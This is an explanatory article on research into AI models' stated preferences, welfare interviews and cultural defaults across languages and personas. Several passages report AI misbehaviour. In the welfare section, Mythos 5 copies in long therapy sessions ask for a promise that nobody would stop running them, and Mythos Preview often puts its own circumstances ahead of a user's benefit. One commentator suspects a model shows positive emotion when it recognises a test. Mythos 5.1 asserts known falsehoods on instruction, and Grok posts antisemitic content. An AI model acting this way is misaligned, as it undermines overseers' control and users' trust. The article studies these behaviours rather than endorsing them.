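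Anthropic compared models' task preferences with directions in their internal activity that correspond to emotions, which it had found by having models process stories whose characters felt a given emotion. For Mythos Preview, "awestruck" (0.50) and "amazed" (0.49) correlated most strongly with preference for a task, while "indifferent" correlated negatively (−0.61). In all four models tested, preference correlated with how intense the emotions were (0.35 to 0.43), but not consistently with how pleasant they were (−0.14 to 0.22). For Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions most associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic concludes that the models represent more engagement on preferred tasks but not necessarily more positive feeling, probably because many of these tasks involve hard problems or people in trouble.

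### From Opus 4 to Mythos 5

Anthropic first included a welfare assessment in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to a later account of its results, Opus 4 strongly avoided harmful tasks and slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones. Its five favourite tasks included the artwork about animal senses and a cheap portable water filter. When offered these two, Mythos Preview chose the artwork because it was more captivating, though it described the filter as more useful.

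The later reports describe the top of each model's ranking as follows:

| Model | Among its highest-rated tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Debugging, mathematical proofs, ethical dilemmas |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ethical dilemmas, urgent debugging, writing a villanelle |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Practical help when the stakes are high, inventing worlds, expert explanations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ethical and personal dilemmas, AI introspection, inventing worlds and languages |
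| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly technical tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Creative stories, inventing worlds, reasoning about introspection |

The tasks at the bottom changed much less. Revenge, harassment, sabotage and hacking come last for model after model.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has the strongest preference of any model tested for tasks that are difficult, beneficial and generative (requiring invention rather than retrieval). Drawing on the same results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Fable and Mythos* that Mythos 5's preference rose with generativity across the whole scale, as Mythos Preview's had. Its preference also rose with difficulty slightly more steeply than Mythos Preview's, but fell for the hardest tasks.

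Claude's preference for hard tasks has therefore grown since 2025, but its preferred subjects haven't changed steadily. Opus 4.8, released between the two Mythos models, mostly preferred technical work. The Mythos models may share some training that the Opus line lacks, but Anthropic says it is uncertain how these preferences arise. It also warns against being reassured by a model's love of challenge just because the same trait would seem healthy in a person.

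### An independent test

Another experimenter, writing on a forum, tested whether such preferences are consistent by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 12 options. Ten were the tasks that Opus 4 had liked most and least, and the other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models chose an option but did not have to carry it out. In one condition they answered freely, and a third model worked out what they had chosen. In the other, a fixed answer format forced them to pick an option.

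The experimenter estimated a rating for each option and set "Do nothing" to zero. Each task's rating fell on the same side of zero for both models and in both formats. Any assistant that refuses seriously harmful requests would show the same pattern, since five of the tasks were pleasant and the other five included denying the Holocaust and engineering a lethal virus. The size of a task's rating often depended on the format, and for some tasks the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Free answers might differ because they leave room for reasoning, or because the models often refused to choose between two bad options. Haiku sometimes recognised the test, and once wrote, "I don't have hidden preferences between bad options."

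The comparisons used five wordings to make the ratings more robust, but the experimenter reports only the combined results, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered.

The test also offered sequences of two tasks, in the forced format only. If ratings measure how much a model wants something, the rating of a sequence should be close to the sum of its parts:

$$r(A \text{ then } B) \approx r(A) + r(B).$$

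The sums and the ratings were clearly but imperfectly correlated. Haiku rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. That preference might be sensible, but a single number per task can't represent it.

### Claude talking to Claude

In another experiment, for its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had each model talk to a second copy of itself for 30 turns with no task, and repeated this 200 times per model. The instruction was some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

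Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 mostly talked about consciousness, which was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations. Some of these conversations ended in what Anthropic calls a *spiritual bliss attractor state*, with long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. This happened in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, which contained 1,306 emoji on average. It did not happen in the 4.5 generation or later.

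| Model | Most common topic | Most common ending reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Discussing why they can't stop (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5 per cent of conversations for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the change is probably smaller than that figure suggests, because the uncertainty it discussed was mostly about its own experiences. One conversation opened with "What's your experience like right now?", much as an Opus 4 conversation had opened by asking what kind of consciousness or experience the other model had. Conversations that start with such similar questions can end up in different categories. The models also still thank each other at times. In one example,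 two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, told each other that it had been real, said thank you and then kept saying goodbye.

Telling a model that it may act freely makes its freedom an obvious topic, so the instruction isn't neutral. One copy of Mythos Preview began by remarking on the unusual latitude. The other speaker is also an AI, so the question of what it's like to be one comes up naturally. A fairer comparison would be to give half of the pairs a plainer instruction, such as "Please begin", and check whether consciousness came up as often.

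Thirty turns can also turn a slight leaning into a near certainty. Suppose that each turn has a 5 per cent chance of moving the conversation to consciousness and that neither copy ever changes the subject back. The chance of getting there within 30 turns is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

A person talking to Sonnet 4 might hardly notice such a leaning, because they would keep changing the subject. Anthropic thinks the conversations reveal distinct "personalities", but is unsure when to call them that and when to call them trained habits of style.

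Staff also repeatedly sent models only the word "hi". Claude Sonnet 3.5 replied with irritation and said it would stop responding, Opus 3 treated the repetition as a meditation, Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Mythos Preview invented serial stories with large casts, including one with a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The comparison is suggestive, but only Mythos Preview was tested this way at scale. The other models had one-off tests, and a second attempt with Opus 4 might have produced a parody. Mythos Preview followed a consistent pattern of about seven confused turns, then a form of entertainment that grew for 50 to 100 turns, then a decline into single emoji.

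### When the company asks

Anthropic chose the tests, ran them on its own product and decided what to publish. When asked in the company's Slack which training run it would undo, Mythos Preview answered, "whichever one taught me to say 'i don't have preferences'". The bot had instructions to speak up when it had something thoughtful or funny to contribute, and staff picked this answer as one of their favourites. It shows that Mythos Preview can be funny about its preferences, but it isn't evidence that the model resents denying them.

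Claude models also do much of the assessing. For example, Opus 4.6 interviewed Mythos Preview about its circumstances, and Opus 4.8 interviewed Mythos 5. A reader of the report on Opus 4.8 objected that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic also brought in outsiders to assess Mythos Preview, including a clinical psychiatrist and Eleos AI Research. Eleos found the model less suggestible than its predecessors but prone to hedging about its experience.

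Third, the answers depend on who seems to be asking. Anthropic had models choose between an improvement in their own circumstances, such as more say in their training, and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. With only the question in the prompt, Mythos Preview chose its own circumstances 59 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent when the model was told that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 91 per cent when it was also told that training may lead models to undervalue their welfare. (One passage of the report reverses the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 were 47, 80 and 90 per cent. These shifts, caused by adding one or two sentences to the prompt, are persona leakage.

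In its report on Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that comparisons between models, and between different improvements, are more informative than the percentages themselves. This seems right for models, since those tested with Mythos Preview kept the same order under every framing, but doubtful for improvements. Opus 4.8's two highest priorities were a say in training and in the deployment of its successors, but they fell to ninth and twelfth place when the prompt didn't mention the welfare team. According to Opus 4.8's reasoning, these improvements were then too speculative to matter much. Its lowest priorities, including the ability to end conversations and better memory, stayed low with either prompt.

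The emotions that Anthropic measured inside Mythos 5 also became more positive when a question began with a greeting from the welfare team. Mowshowitz suspects that training has taught the model to show positive emotion when it recognises a test. He also considers a more innocent explanation, that the model infers from the greeting that there is no distressed user to worry about. He suggests making the comparison with a joyful user instead to tell the two explanations apart.

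Training can also shape what a model says about itself. Anthropic estimated which training examples contributed to Mythos Preview's frequent professions of uncertainty, and found that they often included material about Claude's character, specifically about whether models are conscious. Anthropic calls the habit excessive and, in some cases, "overly performative". Answers from Opus 4.6, an earlier model, were even more formulaic. It began 54 per cent of its answers about its own circumstances with "This is a question I", while no five-word phrase appeared in more than 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's.

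This objection also appears in recent models' own answers. In 83 per cent of interviews, Mythos Preview's answers included a warning that its self-reports might be unreliable because they came from training. When interviewers asked why, 96 per cent of its explanations included Anthropic's interest in what those reports contain. Such warnings appeared in about 20 per cent of the final statements from Opus 4 and 4.1, and about 80 per cent of those from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But these warnings may also come from training. Anthropic doubts that they come from advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the newer models may have been trained on more discussion of the problem.

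In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. More broadly, he objects that an obvious welfare interview with Anthropic brings out one side of a model, which the company may mistake for the whole. Anthropic found some evidence for this in Mythos 5. After long simulated therapy sessions, some copies said they wanted thanks from the company, a hidden copy of themselves or a promise that nobody would stop running them. These answers were unlike the calm ones in the ordinary interviews. But Anthropic had picked three striking transcripts, and this sort of drift was rarer in Mythos 5 than in most earlier models. Anthropic therefore expects the interviews to represent most copies in use, but has no measure of how many.

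System prompts could have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. A company could presumably use a system prompt to give the model favourites too.

Context also affected Claude's estimate of the probability that it deserves moral consideration. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model first put this at 41 per cent. After it received a draft of its own system card and extensive internal documents, its estimates fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. Mowshowitz calls this stacking the deck. A person might also change their estimate after reading new evidence, but Anthropic had written the evidence that Claude received.

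## The same question in other languages

Almost all the probes so far were in English. Assadi tried once in French, and Claude gave a different answer. A model with one set of cultural preferences should name much the same favourites whatever language the question is in. If it has a separate set for each language, most experimenters have measured only its English preferences.

### The neighbour's dinner

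Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CULTURE-GEN*, studied which cultures a model defaults to when the prompt names none. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B unfinished sentences such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The eight topics were music, films or shows, musical instruments, exercise, food, clothing, and a picture and a statue at the front door. Most versions gave the neighbour a nationality from a list of 110 countries and regions, and one version gave no nationality. Each model completed every version 100 times at temperature 1.

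GPT-4 Turbo then extracted the specific things mentioned, which the researchers call culture symbols. "Songs by Vitas" counted as one, but "traditional Albanian music" was too vague. To decide which cultures a symbol belonged to, the researchers put it into sentences such as "My neighbor probably practices qi gong. My neighbor is probably Chinese", trying all 110 nationalities. The model that had produced the symbol calculated a probability for each sentence. The researchers assigned the symbol to every culture that scored above average and whose completions had mentioned it. Mistral linked qi gong to six nationalities (Austrian and five from East or Southeast Asia) and swimming to 46. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so the researchers skipped this step for its symbols.

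When the prompt gave no nationality, the symbols from GPT-4 and Mistral overlapped most with those of Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. This doesn't show that the models assumed a particular nationality. A symbol such as swimming counts towards dozens of countries, so a country can score highly because its symbols are common everywhere. The prompts were also all in English, and someone who writes in English about a neighbour probably lives in an English-speaking country. The Llama and Mistral models were base models, because the researchers couldn't get valid answers from the assistant versions. Mistral's default neighbour therefore comes from its training text and isn't evidence of an assistant's taste.

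Even when a prompt says nothing about the user, the completion can also imply a particular kind of reader. For Eastern European, Middle Eastern and African-Islamic cultures, the models often added explanations, such as "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which an Algerian reader wouldn't need.

Later work also finds a narrow default. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) put questions from an international values survey to five open-weight models. When the prompts named no country, the models' answers all fell in a small region of a map on which the countries themselves are widely spread. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that models "default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures", even though they encode information about many others. A simple classifier using the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B scored 53.2 per cent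 at identifying which of 22 countries a statement about culture concerned, compared with 4.5 per cent by chance.

### The greatest poet in ten languages

In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" in ten languages. The questions covered 15 professions and five adjectives, such as "greatest" and "most influential". GPT-4o translated each question into the chosen language and the answer back into English. Five runs of every combination produced 11,250 answers.

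The answers converged on a few people. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4 per cent of answers about computer scientists, Adam Smith in 96.3 per cent about economists and Shakespeare in 87.9 per cent about writers. Shakespeare was the most common writer in every language, and Newton the most common mathematician. The answers varied more for political figures. Gandhi was the most common in six languages, but Mao Zedong was the most common in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

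Goethals and Rhue measured diversity by how unusual the names were. If $p(i)$ is the share of all answers that mention person $i$, the novelty of a set of names $R$ is

$$\text{novelty}(R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} -\log_2 p(i).$$

A name that appears in half of all answers contributes 1 to novelty, and a name that appears in one answer in eight contributes 3. Averaged over the languages, novelty was 1.32 for economists and 3.00 for poets, so changing the language brought in more new names for poets than for economists. Goethals and Rhue also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of mentions and close to 1 when a few people get nearly all of them. It was above 0.70 for every profession.

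Even the less famous poets were named across languages. Rabindranath Tagore, who wrote mainly in Bengali, appeared in 230 answers, and each language had only 75 answers about poets, so he must have been named in at least four languages. Languages with more vocabulary in common also had more similar sets of names, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.53 depending on the model. Claude's answers varied least by language. The number of different people it named across all ten languages was 3.2 times its average for a single language, compared with 4.2 times for GPT-4 and 4.3 for Llama. The ratio would be 10 if no name appeared in more than one language.

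The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Urdu had the highest novelty and the most names, 918 compared with 520 for English. The extra names could be South Asian figures who don't come up in response to English prompts, or mistakes by models that write Urdu less well. The software that picked out the names made some mistakes too, since Tim Berners-Lee appears twice in the published list of computer scientists, as "Tim Berners" and "Lee". Llama named 9.35 people per answer in English and only 1.42 in Arabic, which gave lesser-known people far more chances to appear in English.

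The question encourages agreement because, like "What is the greatest animal?", it sounds as if it has a correct answer, so somebody who loves Tagore may still say "Shakespeare". Kruspe (2025) had the same problem in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, after asking ChatGPT-4 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral to name the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and so on. Western countries, above all the United States, dominated the lists, and African and Asian musicians were almost absent. Spanish prompts produced slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts slightly more from China.

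Kruspe also had the models rate each country's music for qualities such as creativity and complexity. Western countries again scored highest, except on tradition, where India tended to score higher. Chinese prompts seemed to raise ratings for the United States and India, but not necessarily for China. If a model only repeated what people write in the language of the prompt, one would expect Chinese prompts to favour Chinese music. Kruspe ran each prompt only three times and found no major effect of language, so small shifts like these could be noise.

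### A person having dinner

The prompts in *MAKIEVAL* (2025), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, don't ask for a verdict. The neutral ones are requests such as "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner", and others make the person someone "from Japan" or give them a name common in a particular country. The study covered 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, seven models and six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. Each model answered every prompt 500 times. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the dishes, book titles and so on, and a program matched them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that gives each thing one identifier in all languages. The researchers calculated four measures:

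| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Granularity | How specific the things mentioned are, such as kung pao chicken instead of stir-fry |
| Diversity | How many different things the texts mention |
| Culture specificity | What share of them comes from the country in question |
| Culture consensus | How far the things mentioned in two languages overlap |

Diversity was sometimes very low. In one case, *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 texts when the English prompt asked for a text about an American reading a favourite book. On average, texts about a country were slightly more diverse in its own language, with 26.5 different things compared with 23.6 in other languages.

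Consensus is the number of things mentioned in both languages divided by the number mentioned in either. If English texts mention two books and German texts mention three, with one book in common, the consensus is 1/4. Average consensus ranged from 0.11 for Mistral 7B to 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B. Consensus was higher between culturally related languages. On food, GPT-4o-mini's consensus was 0.29 for English and German, 0.27 for Japanese and Korean, and 0.15 for English and Hindi.

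An overlap of about a fifth is compatible with Goethals and Rhue's finding of the same people everywhere, because consensus counts every dish equally, however often it is mentioned, whereas figures like Turing's 96.4 per cent describe only the favourites. Suppose that 450 of 500 texts in each language mention sushi, and that each of the other 50 mentions a different dish that appears nowhere else. The consensus is then 1/101, or about 0.01, although nine texts in ten mention the same dish. Zhao and colleagues also don't report the consensus between two batches of texts in the same language. Chance alone would keep that figure below 1, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from language.

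Their results for specificity separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming a country. The table gives the share of things in Llama 3.1 8B's texts that come from each country. Each figure in the last two columns is the share for the neutral prompt plus the published increase when the prompt named the country.

| Country | English, neutral | Own language, neutral | English, country named | Own language, country named |
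|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0% | 8.9% | 22% | 22% |
| China | 0.3% | 3.1% | 20% | 18% |
| India | 0% | 4.4% | 17% | 13% |
| Turkey | 0% | 5.6% | 13% | 18% |
| Germany | 0% | 2.7% | 13% | 15% |

The language of a neutral prompt therefore does influence the text, but most of the things mentioned still don't come from the country where people speak that language. Neutral English prompts produced about ten times as many Italian things as American ones (3.8 and 0.4 per cent), probably because writers in English often give people pasta or pizza for dinner. When the prompt names Japan, Llama mentions as many Japanese things in English as in Japanese, so it can use its knowledge of Japanese food in English but doesn't do so without a cue.

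### Values in Chinese and English

Psychologists have found larger effects of language on values. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT psychological tests in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (giving more weight to relationships and groups) and more holistic (paying more attention to context) than its answers in English, which were more independent and analytic. According to MIT Sloan, Lu's business school, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, shifted in the same way.

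Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, on 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 in most of the original tests. They concluded that the language of the prompt had a minimal effect. But their table lists seven significant effects of language among 32 results (eight models in each of four main experiments), where chance would produce one or two at the 5 per cent significance level. Language therefore seems to affect some models on some tests, but not consistently enough to link each language to a distinct set of cultural tendencies.

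The replication also differed from the original in ways that could hide an effect. The original researchers hadn't released their test items, so Sun and Wang adapted items from the psychological scales the first study cited. They also made the models justify their answers, and Khan and colleagues found that asking for explanations can change a model's preferences considerably. In one of the four experiments, the prompts in both languages told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person", so the language itself would have had little further effect on the answers.

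Models' answers to political questions may differ between languages partly because of training data. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found material from Chinese state-controlled media in training data, and evidence that it influences answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### Three explanations and a crossed design

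Suppose Claude names more French books when asked in French. One explanation is the training text. French readers discuss different books, so a model that continues French text will tend to produce the titles common in it. Claude might also infer that the user is French and choose books they would know or admire, which is user mirroring. A third possibility is that the question evokes a different persona, a somewhat French assistant. In that case its favourite films and drinks should change too, and its invented memories might be set in Lyon instead of San Francisco.

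A French question with a French answer can't distinguish these explanations, because all of them predict French books. The experimenter has to vary the language of the question, what the user says about themselves and the language of the answer separately. In their simplest forms, the explanations make these predictions about whether the favourites will shift towards French ones:

| Prompt | Training text | Inferred user | French persona |
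|---|---|---|---|
| French question, French answer | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| English question from a stated French speaker, English answer | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| French question that asks for an English answer | No shift | Shift | Shift |
| French question from a stated American learning French, French answer | Shift | No shift | Shift |

In an invented example, Claude names a French book first in 10 per cent of conversations entirely in English and 40 per cent of those entirely in French. The share is 12 per cent when the user asks in English but says they speak French, and 35 per cent when the question is in French and the answer in English. The language of the question then accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points between the all-English and all-French conversations, and the language of the answer for the other 5. Saying that the user speaks French adds 2 points to the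 all-English figure. With 200 conversations per prompt, the 25-point difference is about six times its standard error, while the 5-point and 2-point differences could easily be due to chance. This pattern would be evidence against mirroring and for the French persona.

The table assumes that the training text affects answers through the language the model writes in. But French words in the question might be enough to bring up French associations, whatever language the answer is in. Training text and persona would then predict the same shifts, so the experimenter would also have to ask the base model the same questions and see whether the books it names change in the same way.

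Prompts that state the user's background also need care. "I'm a French speaker" is a much more explicit cue than a question in French, and it could make the model adopt a French persona as well as assume a French audience. It also doesn't specify a country, since French speakers may come from Dakar or Montreal. Dialect, register and the user's name can give similar hints, so the experimenter should keep them constant.

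The answers need checking too. In the MAKIEval tests, Qwen answered in Chinese up to 80 per cent of the time, whatever language the prompt used, and Mistral often answered in English. Zhao and colleagues had to add an instruction to use the right language. Matching titles through Wikidata, as they did, would stop *L'Étranger* and *The Stranger* from counting as two books.

What developers should do about the differences depends on which explanation is right. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) removes the country from multiple-choice questions about culture and treats disagreement between languages as a fault to correct. That makes sense if the disagreement is an accident of the training text, but if it comes from a sensible guess about the user, correcting it could make the answers less useful.

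### A partial test on newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, ran part of such a design on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He gave them ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, in English or the local language. In some versions the user added "I am from India" or another country. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The dilemmas in English without a country scored 4.23 on average. The other averages include these:

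| Country | Own language, no country stated | Own language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| All nine countries outside the US | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

For China and Mexico, the local language lowered the score somewhat, and stating the user's country lowered it further, to nearly the same level in either language. The stated country therefore affected the advice more than the language did. This fits the explanation that the models adapt their advice to the user, although here they were told the country and didn't have to infer it. For India, however, Hindi alone accounted for most of the change.

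The scoring models were told which country each user came from, which may have biased them towards rating Indian advice as collectivist. Nigeria provides a check because the local language used there was English. When the prompts didn't mention a country, the Nigerian and American versions were identical, and the advice scored 4.17 and 4.23 respectively. Telling the scorers "Nigeria" instead of "USA" therefore made little difference. When the user mentioned Nigeria, the score fell to about 3.8, so the advice itself must have changed.

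Once the country was known, language had a small effect that differed by model. Compared with English, the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist ($p = 0.017$) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist ($p = 0.034$). GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. After the usual correction for testing three models, which requires $p < 0.0167$, the Claude and Gemini results are not significant either.

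Models can infer a user's cultural background and still not use it in their answers. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested this in conversations with six levels of cue, from none to "I am from [country]", by checking whether the models used that country's currency and its units for temperature and distance. A model asked a question in French may therefore infer that the user is French without changing the books it names.

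Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the language of the answer separately, so we can't tell the effect of reading Hindi from that of writing it. The dilemmas were also requests for advice, and a good adviser would consider where the user lives. A model has no such reason to consider the user's country when naming its own favourite books, so stating a country could affect its favourites much less.

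## How wording evokes a persona, and how a design can limit it

The language of a question can change a model's persona, but so can its verb, the options it offers, the user's name and way of writing, the system prompt and anything said earlier in the conversation. An experimenter can remove some of these cues but has to vary the rest.

### The user's name

ChatGPT can store facts about its users, and OpenAI has found that the most common one is the user's name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite this finding in *Presumed Cultural Identity* and test how models respond to a name. They took the 30 most popular first names among Facebook users in each of 30 countries, half men's and half women's. The system prompt gave the user's name and asked for help with questions about food and drink, clothing, or traditions. Another model judged whether each reply leaned towards one culture, mainly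 by its first suggestion. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 91 per cent of the time.

Models also lean towards some cultures when the user gives no name, most often those of countries such as the United States, Turkey, China and Italy. Pawar and colleagues therefore subtracted this default:

$$\text{effect of a name} = \text{share of leaning replies with the name} - \text{share without a name}.$$

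The average effect was small. The share of replies that leaned towards the name's culture rose from 0.1 to 5 per cent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for traditions. But for some countries, including Japan, Korea and India, the effect was 20 to 35 percentage points. Replies can also lean towards the wrong country. For users called Maria, the bias was 11.5 per cent towards Mexico, 9.0 towards Italy and 0.8 towards Portugal, so a Portuguese Maria is much more likely to receive Mexican suggestions than Portuguese ones.

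These were requests for help, like the personal dilemmas in the previous section, so names may matter less for a model's own favourites. Nobody seems to have tested this. The same control would work, comparing conversations that include no name with others that include names from several countries. Most experimenters can leave the name out, unless they use an account whose memory adds it.

### The user's way of writing

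Style also gives information about a writer. In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) asked several open-source models to infer singers' gender and ethnicity from more than 10,000 song lyrics. The models had some success without training for the task. Most leaned towards North American singers, while DeepSeek-1.5B leaned towards Asian ones.

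A song contains far more text than a question about books, and a model may recognise a famous song without inferring anything from its style. The leaning towards North America is more relevant to probes of taste, because a model that assumes an unknown writer is North American will assume the same of a user whose prompt says nothing about them.

Hints of this kind affect answers less than plain statements do. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports that models fit their answers to a culture much better when the prompt names it, with a gap of more than 10 per cent in most of the models. An experimenter who writes "I'm from Korea" in the prompt will probably overestimate how much an ordinary Korean user's phrasing changes the answers.

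Assadi noticed that Claude's tone changed when he introduced himself in different ways and tried to write like a 35-year-old woman or a 16-year-old boy. But Claude's tone could change without affecting its taste. For example, it might recommend *Invisible Cities* to both personas and just use more exclamation marks with the boy.

### Neutral and charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures how emotional wording affects answers about politics, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had a neutral prompt, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged one from each side. The neutral prompt about the US border, for example, asked about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged versions described racist militarisation or an invasion.

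GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the largest effect. Overall, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported the same findings the same day, but OpenAI had supplied the research, so the article isn't an independent check.

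OpenAI lists amplifying the user's view, a form of user mirroring, among the three most common kinds of bias. However, the five versions of each question differ in content as well as tone. On one topic, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while a conservative version asks why the media opposes having children young. A model could answer these differently without responding to tone. Charged wording might also affect taste more than these scores suggest, since developers are unlikely to train models to be neutral about novels.

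Matching the prompts more closely would help. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method compares a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. To test taste, the five-books question could follow a remark about a long week at the office in one prompt and a long week on a building site in the other.

### Grok, Grak and Elvira

The system prompt describes the assistant to the model, sometimes in a few words. On 8 July 2025, a new version of xAI's Grok wrote antisemitic and violent posts, and xAI later published part of the system prompt used that day. In it, xAI called Grok "maximally based" and told it not to fear offending politically correct people. "Based" is a term of praise used mostly in right-wing internet culture. In June, xAI's owner Elon Musk had also asked people on X to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok.

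Assadi tested whether a model would infer the rest of the character from material like this. He gave a base model, Llama 3.1, the published lines and some sample dialogues he had written from replies to Musk's request. To keep the model from drawing on its training data about Grok, he called the assistant "Grak" and its company "XYZAI". He reproduced Grok's answers on three of the subjects that had caused the scandal. He thought xAI had probably fine-tuned Grok on the replies or on similar text, rather than only using them in a prompt, and he used a base model as an easy way to approximate the result.

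A commenter objected that the names "Grak" and "XYZAI" were so obvious that a capable model would treat the prompt as a request for a parody of Grok. Assadi then renamed the assistant "Elvira" and the company "InfinityAI", and removed a line that mentioned X. He could still reproduce the behaviour but needed more tries, and he accepted that parody may have played a part. He found this interesting because his copy of Llama dated from 2024, before Grok's best-known scandals.

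"More tries" is hard to interpret without a count. Suppose that the prompt produces the behaviour in 10 per cent of runs with Grak and 5 per cent with Elvira. In 20 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88 \quad\text{for Grak and}\quad 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 \quad\text{for Elvira}.$$

Someone who kept trying would probably succeed with either name, even though one of them doubled the rate. Assadi changed the name and deleted the line at the same time, so either change could explain the difference.

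The dialogues were probably a much stronger cue than the name. The same commenter had earlier argued that the system prompt alone did not reproduce Grok's behaviour, and the dialogues gave the model examples of how this assistant talks. A better experiment would run each combination of name and dialogues 100 times, including "Grak" with harmless dialogues, and count the results. If that assistant stayed harmless, the parody explanation would be much less plausible.

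In a test of favourite books, the experimenter can avoid most of this by sending the question through a developer interface with no system prompt. Claude will usually still identify itself as Claude, because it learned the name in training. It would be worth using the system prompt in some conversations to give the assistant an unfamiliar name, to see whether *Gödel, Escher, Bach* remains a favourite.

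### Personas that the experimenter assigns

An experimenter can also assign a persona deliberately and see how it affects the model's stated tastes. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this using 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on the arts. For each respondent, they told a model to be someone of the same age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home, then asked whether it liked each of 17 kinds of music. Repeating this 60 times per respondent across three models gave 554,940 sets of answers.

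| Share who like it | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 95.1% |
| Gospel | 26.5% | 86.5% | 75.9% | 88.6% |
| Folk | 18.8% | 82.4% | 45.3% | 60.9% |
| Jazz | 27.7% | 64.9% | 31.6% | 57.2% |
| Reggae | 16.1% | 6.9% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Average of all 17 | 24.2% | 45.9% | 39.8% | 46.1% |

The personas liked far more music than the people did, and their tastes depended much more on demographics. Among otherwise similar people, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, compared with about 56 points among the personas. For bluegrass, the gap between white people and others was 12 points in the survey and about 50 among the personas. The models also failed to reproduce differences that contradict stereotypes. Women in the survey liked country music more than men did, by 5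 points, but this gap almost disappeared among the personas.

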